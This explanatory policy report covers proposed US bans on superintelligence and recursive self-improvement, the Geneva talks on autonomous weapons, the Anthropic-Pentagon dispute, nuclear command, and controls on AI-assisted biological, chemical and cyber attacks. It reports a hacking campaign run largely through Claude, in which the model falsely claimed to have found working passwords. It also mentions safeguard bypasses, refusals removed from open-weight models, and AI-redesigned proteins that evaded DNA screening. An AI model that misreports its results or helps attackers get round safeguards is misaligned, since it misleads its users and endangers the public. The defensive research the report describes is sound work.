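Part of the dispute is about timing. Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first and negotiate afterwards, while Hassabis and Amodei want others to stop at the same time. Stopping first would show that Washington was serious, and since most of the leading developers are American, it would probably delay superintelligence somewhat even without a treaty. But the United States would also give up the main thing it has to offer in a negotiation. A lasting ban needs other countries to join, and each would want a way to verify that the rest were complying.

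### What polls show

Polls show wide support for restricting advanced AI, but the level depends heavily on the question. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87 per cent favoured a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, while 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the 27-point gap.

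The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, shortly before it released the Statement on Superintelligence. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines supporters of a conditional ban with supporters of a permanent one, so it would be wrong to cite it as support for the Sanders-Casar bill.

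In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The result is more convincing because Gallup told respondents that the rules might slow development, but it did not ask them about a ban.

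All three polls predate the Hugging Face incident, which may have increased support. None included a question on whether people would give up an AI product they already use, or accept a ban if China refused to join. Opponents of the Sanders-Casar bill would emphasise these drawbacks.

### A narrower ban and the next Congress

Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and some people who worry about superintelligence do not support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

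Casar now wants to start with a narrower bill. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans. The restriction he described would last until people have better control of the situation, which is closer to a conditional ban than to the permanent one in his first bill.

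Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a similar plan in September. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban AI that improves itself until federal safeguards are in place, and violators could face criminal penalties, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary and part of a wider bill to regulate the industry.

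A ban on recursive self-improvement is easier to defend because it targets a practice that companies can choose to avoid, and nobody would have to decide whether a system is smarter than people. But legislators would still have to define the practice. When asked on the podcast how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the earlier bill. Reason found that that bill uses the term only once and does not define it.

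AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a law that forbids all such help would stop most current AI development. If the law forbids only development without human involvement, a company can comply by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understands little of it. A workable rule might limit how much computing power a company may devote to automated AI research, or require people to review certain decisions, such as starting to train a new model. Inspectors would then need access to the company's internal records, which can be hard to get, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

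The Democrats will control both houses from January, so their leaders can schedule hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with a two-thirds majority in each house. Trump told the UN in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A ban would therefore need many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president. Some on the right may be open to it. Bannon signed the 2025 statement, and Axios notes that he and Sanders already agree in opposing data centres. Sanders also wants to make the issue part of election campaigns. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

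## Rules on AI in weapons and nuclear command

The EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve only military purposes, and armed forces work mostly under older law written for weapons that people aim. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed for more than ten years whether autonomous weapons need their own rules, and in November 2026 they postponed the decision again.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

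The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A landmine is a crude example because it explodes without anyone choosing the victim.

Diplomats working through a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) have a longer definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, defines such a system as any combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person has set the target's parameters, and even if it only destroys objects.

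"Meaningful human control" is the demand that a person understands a weapon's use of force and can decide on it or stop it, but the term has no agreed legal definition. The December draft instead proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the situation.

### Testing the definitions

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead. It circles until it finds a target, then dives into it. An operator might mark out a square ten kilometres wide, set the munition to look for armoured vehicles, and launch it. If it attacks one 40 minutes later, the operator will have approved the square and the type of target but never seen that vehicle.

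Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, explained its final definition of an autonomous weapon to delegates in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session. A system meets the definition if it selects its own targets within a class, such as armoured vehicles, but not if the people planning the attack have picked out a particular formation. In den Bosch added that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A munition that normally requires the operator to confirm each target would therefore still count if it can also attack without confirmation.

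Whether the operator has meaningful control depends largely on where the square is. The operator can predict the result fairly well in open desert, with a tank unit and nobody else for miles, but much less well beside a town. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 33 kilometres in 40 minutes, so everything the operator saw in the square could have left before the attack, and a convoy of ambulances could have arrived. A smaller square, a shorter flight and a radio link for calling off the munition would each restore some control. But enemies jam radio links, which is one reason armies want munitions that work without them.

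Delegates have not agreed on whether human control exercised in advance is enough. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked them whether a person can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, it may be enough for a person to approve the area where the weapon will operate. If not, any weapon that then selects its own target is unacceptable, even in an empty desert.

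Suppose a program analyses drone footage and phone records and proposes targets to an officer, who has 20 seconds to accept or reject each one. The program isn't an autonomous weapon under either definition, because a person intervenes before every attack. At that speed the officer makes 180 decisions an hour. If the program is right nine times out of ten, 18 of those 180 proposals are wrong, and the officer has to spot them with no time to look at the evidence. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias.

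The officer may well have less real control than the operator in the desert, yet the draft covers only the operator's weapon. It tells states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but only in autonomous weapons. This is a serious gap because armies already use half-automated systems like the officer's. A Reuters story in ThePrint mentions concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

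### What the law of armed conflict already requires

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every weapon, including those invented after states agreed on it. Much of the argument in Geneva is about whether its three main rules on attacks are enough.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. They must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and software that recognises a uniform may not recognise surrender.
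- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. There is no formula for this. The same bridge may be worth a great deal in the morning and nothing by the evening, after the enemy has crossed it.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must cancel an attack if they find that it would break the other rules. In the example of the loitering munition, nobody can cancel the attack if the radio link has failed.

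These rules bind the people who plan and launch an attack. A commander who launches a munition without being able to foresee its effects may already be acting unlawfully. It is less clear who is responsible when a commander decides reasonably but the machine then makes a terrible mistake. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and courts cannot try software. In den Bosch told Reuters that some states want new rules to close this supposed gap in accountability.

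Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. The US carries out legal reviews anyway under its own policy, while Türkiye told the expert group that it would conduct them only in accordance with its own obligations.

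Software makes these reviews harder because an update can change which objects a drone attacks after a state has reviewed it. It's unclear how large a change has to be before the drone counts as a new weapon. The December draft would have had states review any modification that significantly affects how a system finds and attacks targets. The final version omits this. France complained about the omission in September, and the United States agreed that the group had needed more time for the question.

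### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, and in 1995 they banned blinding lasers before the weapons reached the battlefield. The ban is a useful precedent for treaty supporters, although no army depended on blinding lasers.

The convention works by consensus, so any one party can stop a decision, even one to adopt a protocol that would bind only the states that accept it. Russia could let the others negotiate a ban and never join, but it would still have reason to object, since a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries that haven't joined.

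Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers of rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes the first as a ban on systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control, or that target people. The second would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody could use them without such control.

The December draft had the same structure, but its first tier was much narrower. It forbade autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Existing law forbids nearly all of these weapons. The draft did not explicitly ban targeting people.

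Its second tier was more useful because it turned "control" into things an officer can check, but it only said what states "should" do. It asked them to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also asked them to make sure that the system can't significantly change its own mission without a person, and that someone can switch it off in time or it disables itself. Finally, it asked them to restrict these weapons to "military objects", which read literally would exclude attacks on soldiers.

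In September 2025, 42 countries said an earlier draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the number later passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In August 2026, the ICRC urged the group to adopt the complete set of elements and strengthen it.

The group weakened it instead. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. France regretted the loss of the limits on a system changing its own mission. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human control.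 The final report kept a shared definition, a statement that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law, and measures to reduce risk. In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result". That is generous, but the United States and Russia had accepted a common description of these weapons, which the group had failed to agree on for years.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

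The group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had jointly appealed for binding rules. They called the conference "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week and that a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. He sympathizes with the protocol's supporters and relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, but his account of how the text shrank is unusually detailed.

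By Thursday evening, objectors had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal. On Friday the protocol was renamed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, then a protocol again, and later "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text that would have let them "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m. both had been removed, and states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument.

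The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will not decide whether it is binding until the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The group may produce a voluntary code or nothing at all, so Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) overstates the outcome in calling it a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. Any party can still block a binding text in 2028, as it could in 2026.

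### Votes and positions

Resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily since 2023 in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. They are non-binding recommendations, but they show where governments stand. The table shows the first vote, held in the Assembly's disarmament committee in 2023, and the full Assembly's votes in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 figures come from the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the 2024 figures from the UN's record of the vote, and the 2025 figures from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

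| | 2023 (committee) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For** | 164 | 166 | 164 |
| **Against** | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| **Abstaining** | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| **United States** | For | For | Against |
| **Russia** | Against | Against | Against |
| **China** | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| **India** | Against | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |

The 2025 resolution asked the parties to the convention to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 another resolution received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote totals have hardly changed in four years, but the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions under President Biden, now votes with Russia.

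The two countries' positions differ slightly. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Weapons with better sensors might make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers do, but that only supports allowing the weapons that prove to make fewer mistakes. The claim would also be easier to believe if states published their tests.

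The United States prefers voluntary norms. In September it asked for several more years, more meetings and expert subgroups to work out how existing law applies. Some of this is reasonable, since questions such as how to review software updates are difficult. But Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week, and Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if they would only repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

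China said little and asked for a mandate reached by consensus. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons few armies would want. One criterion was that the weapon could not be stopped once launched. India wants the group to keep deliberating and opposes anything that would stigmatise new technology. Like Russia, it opposes taking the subject to another forum.

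Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That is a majority of the UN's members, though the count includes states that are hesitant about a binding instrument.

Løvold concludes that these states will now have to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did so for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, writing treaties without the states that were unwilling to take part. South Africa wants binding rules but warns that a separate treaty would split the talks and leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons. Several members of the landmine treaty have also recently moved to leave it, which shows that a ban can weaken when its members feel threatened.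 Still, a separate treaty could set a clear standard within a few years, and a protocol under the convention would not bind Russia or the United States either unless they chose to join.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

Without a treaty, most limits on autonomous weapons are ones that armies set for themselves. The best known is US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, so it could allow a loitering munition that chooses its own targets within a set area.

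The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen, and autonomous if it selects its own targets. The definition In den Bosch gave in September makes much the same distinction, which may help explain why the United States could accept it. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before soldiers receive it, after checking that it works reliably in realistic conditions and that operators can understand it. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at crewed ships. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

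These checks are stricter than anything most countries have published. But the directive does not ban any type of weapon, and the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress because it is only department policy.

Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract. The Pentagon was using its Claude models on classified networks, under terms that barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

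The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

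The Pentagon had a fair point that a supplier shouldn't decide how the army uses AI. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and an army can't have a company ruling on each operation. But a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from another, and the Pentagon promptly did. OpenAI's agreement, announced on the day of Trump's order, barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This limit is much weaker than Anthropic's because the policy is largely Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes. Only Congress could bind the army to a limit like Anthropic's whatever model it buys.

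### Nuclear command

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time American and Chinese leaders had said this together. They signed no agreement, and Biden left office two months later.

Britain, France and the United States had made a broader pledge in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the people and machines that warn a leader that an attack has begun, whereas the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself. Russia had made no comparable pledge when Biden and Xi met.

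In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false and reported it as such, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He had no authority to launch anything. If software had replaced him and passed the alarm up the chain of command, a human would still have decided whether to use nuclear weapons, as the Lima statement calls for, but would have had only a few minutes to decide, based on a false report.

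The statement also allows a leader to authorize a launch in advance. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if an attack destroyed the leadership, though it reportedly kept a small crew in the chain. A government could automate the crew's role and still cite the leader's original order as the human decision. The two presidents also did not explain how either side could check the other's systems, which are among the most closely guarded secrets.

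In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This would cover judging whether a warning of attack is real, as Petrov did, as well as the president's decision to launch. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes this resolution and a companion on military AI more broadly as pioneering efforts. The nuclear resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having them. China did not vote against the resolution.

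The three governments that made the broadest pledge voted against a resolution that called for something very similar. The resolution also includes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as an eventual goal, so they may have had a reason to object that was unrelated to AI. Or they may prefer a promise they can interpret for themselves.

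## Controls on AI-assisted biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Terrorist groups do not take part in treaty negotiations, and they will ignore an AI company's terms of use. To hinder people who misuse AI, governments look for control points, which are steps in an attack that the attacker cannot skip and a government can monitor. For example, bomb-makers need certain chemicals, so EU law requires shops to report suspicious purchases of them. A good control point must also cause little trouble for everyone else, because nearly everyone who buys these chemicals has an ordinary reason.

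Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that AI now affects nearly every step of developing a biological weapon. They identify DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a computer into physical genetic material, as the main control point. Chemical attackers also need physical materials, but hackers need only a computer and a flaw in someone else's software, so governments have much less to monitor in cyberattacks.

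### How much AI helps an attacker

Two experiments published in early 2026 measured how much language models help people with no training in biology, and their results differ sharply. Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90 per cent of participants reported that the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

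Active Site, another research group, studied the question in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on harmless tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core series of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered the novices slightly or helped them a lot.

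The experiments suggest that AI makes novices much better informed but not clearly better at laboratory work, which is a good reason to control materials and equipment. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that automated laboratories and AI agents add to the danger.

Cyber attacks require no laboratory work. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. This is one company's account of one campaign, so it cannot show how well the same hackers would have done without AI.

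### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The ban depends on purpose, so it already covers a pathogen designed with AI as a weapon. Each party must also forbid such weapons in its national law, which extends the ban to individuals.

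The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Compliance is difficult to check even when a country cooperates, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. In 2001 the United States abandoned talks on an inspection protocol, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies.

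President Trump therefore surprised many experts on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In the same passage he blamed the coronavirus pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role" but, according to the transcript in The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed*, did not explain what data the system would examine or who would run it.

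An AI system could compare scientific papers, trade records and satellite images with what governments declare. But it could not enter a laboratory, and the convention does not oblige governments to supply the records it would need. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the convention's members to spend less time analysing the proposal and more using the political opening. They have made little progress so far. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has reminded them that the convention still has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

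In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". A new prohibition would add little, since the existing one already applies. Better verification would help, but mostly with governments' programmes. For stopping a small group, it matters more whether suppliers will sell it the materials.

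### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA online. Suppliers that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist may have to decide whether a match indicates a risk.

The UK government's voluntary *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* recommends that suppliers also verify the customer's identity for every order. Customers should say in advance if they want a "sequence of concern" and show a legitimate use for it. For some organisms, they must also prove that they are legally authorised to have the sequence. Suppliers should ask customers to update their details every 18 months, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains.

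The United States first tied screening to federal research money in 2024. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how those rules were to take effect in stages, but in May 2025 Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. It arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy only from certified suppliers. These must:

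- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified
- verify their customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Apart from limited offline use, a new machine must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

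This policy places no direct legal duty on suppliers. It binds only buyers with federal funding, so a supplier with only privately funded customers can ignore it. *A risk-based framework* estimates that 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and other countries are no further ahead.

| Place | Rules on screening DNA orders | Status |
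|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers | Phased in until October 2027 |
| **Britain** | Guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| **European Union** | All sellers and makers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
| **New Zealand** | Suppliers would have to screen | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
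| **China** | None nationally, though large suppliers such as BGI say they follow an industry standard | No law |

British ministers are considering legislation, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). American rules may also have some effect abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases worldwide, and think a rule for every supplier selling in the United States could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders.

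### What tests of screening found

In 2023, researchers overseen by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The fragments were harmless as delivered, but the test showed that a company that claims to screen orders can still miss one it should catch. Under the new policy, NIST will therefore test both the software and the suppliers.

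In another study, published in *Science* in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft tested whether AI could make screening obsolete. They used protein-design software to redesign proteins of concern, keeping the shape likely to do the damage but changing the sequence that screening tools look for. The tools missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers then helped the toolmakers write a patch, after which the tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have functioned. The results suggest that screening tools, like antivirus software, need continual updating.

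David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, argues in WinBuzzer's *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening* (2026) that, because screening may fail, there must be other points of control and AI companies will "have to step up".

Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set goals for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post by the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, meeting both goals exactly would leave 28 per cent of all suppliers (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) that might let a dangerous order through. Because an attacker can try more than one supplier, the post also calls for governments and companies to avoid disclosing which suppliers are weak.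 This conflicts with publishing test results so that customers can choose a careful supplier.

Experts broadly welcomed the American policy but found gaps. Esvelt calls some of the policy's key wording vague, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover machines already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have enough money for all the work it must do quickly.

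Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, the Senate bill, by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require suppliers to undergo audits and support ways to detect an order that a customer has split among several companies. An organisation could face a civil penalty of up to $750,000. NTI wants the next Congress to pass a combined version of the two bills early in its term.

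Such a law has unusual support from the industry it would regulate. In June 2026, several makers of synthetic DNA and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Careful suppliers want their competitors to bear the same costs. AI companies have a reason to favour a control that falls on another industry, though that doesn't make it a bad control. *Closing the implementation gap* describes free screening software from an international non-profit, so the cost need not be prohibitive for small suppliers.

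### Chemical weapons and their inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention. Its 193 parties declare their relevant stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, bringing the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes. A party can also request a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member country, though none has done so.

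Inspection works better for chemical weapons than for biological ones, partly because a military chemical stockpile is large and its ingredients pass through factories. A biological agent can be grown from a tiny sample, so counting what a country has destroyed is weak evidence that it has disarmed. Even for chemical weapons, inspectors can only find and report a breach. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to carry out chemical attacks.

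In 2022 researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had set their AI model to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and many new compounds. The researchers made none of them, and making a usable weapon requires much more than a prediction of toxicity. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its routine inspections concentrate on listed substances and large plants, so a new molecule would be illegal as a weapon without appearing on any list.

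Even with AI's help, anyone making a chemical weapon would still need the ingredients. About 40 governments coordinate their export controls on these ingredients, and on biological equipment, through an informal arrangement called the Australia Group. National police and customs officers, not the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), are responsible for stopping private buyers.

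### Who defends against cyberattacks

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns organisations about security flaws and helps them respond to attacks. It can order civilian federal agencies to repair a flaw by a set date but can only advise most private companies. The FBI investigates attacks, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command work against foreign hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice and helps victims of major attacks, and the National Crime Agency pursues the criminals. British regulators can fine operators of essential services that neglect security.

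A researcher who finds a flaw, with or without AI, normally reports it privately to the software's maker. The maker confirms it and writes a patch, often under a deadline of about 90 days, after which the researcher publishes. The flaw then gets an identification number from the CVE programme, an international catalogue that CISA funds, and users install the patch. Much of this system depends on one American contract, and in April 2025 the programme came within a day of losing that funding.

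AI puts pressure on each of these steps. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave large software companies early access to the model so they could fix their products first. Smaller projects, often run by volunteers, may receive more reports than they can check, and some reports are false. Attackers can also use a published patch to locate the flaw and exploit it before users install the fix, which many take weeks to do.

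American and British intelligence agencies keep some security flaws secret instead of having them fixed, so that they can use them for spying. Officials first weigh the benefit against the risk to the public. If AI lets rivals find the same flaws sooner, the case for keeping them secret weakens.

Governments responded to the Mythos tests and the summer's break-ins, including the one at Hugging Face, mostly with voluntary model reviews, demands for incident reports and letters to businesses. In November the White House's AI task force added recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America. In September 2026 the EU began enforcing a broader duty under its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are exploiting. Legislators had set that date in 2024, before any of these incidents. None of these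 measures provides money for hospitals or water companies to replace old software.

### Safeguards inside the model and the open-weight problem

AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that block suspicious conversations, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. These safeguards work before an attacker has ordered any materials, and they are among the few controls that can hinder a cyberattack at the planning stage. But Britain's testers have got past the safeguards of every system they tried, and strict filters also block defenders, as Hugging Face discovered.

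The safeguards matter much less for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The company's filters do not run on the user's computer, nobody can revoke the user's access, and further training can remove its refusals. A determined attacker has little reason to try to bypass the safeguards on a guarded model if an open-weight model is as capable.

Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In August 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the AI Security Institute reported that they had filtered texts relevant to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge, and the filtering had little effect on their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an agent that can search the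 internet might find what its training left out. The method is also poorly suited to preventing cyber attacks, because attacking software takes much the same knowledge as repairing it.

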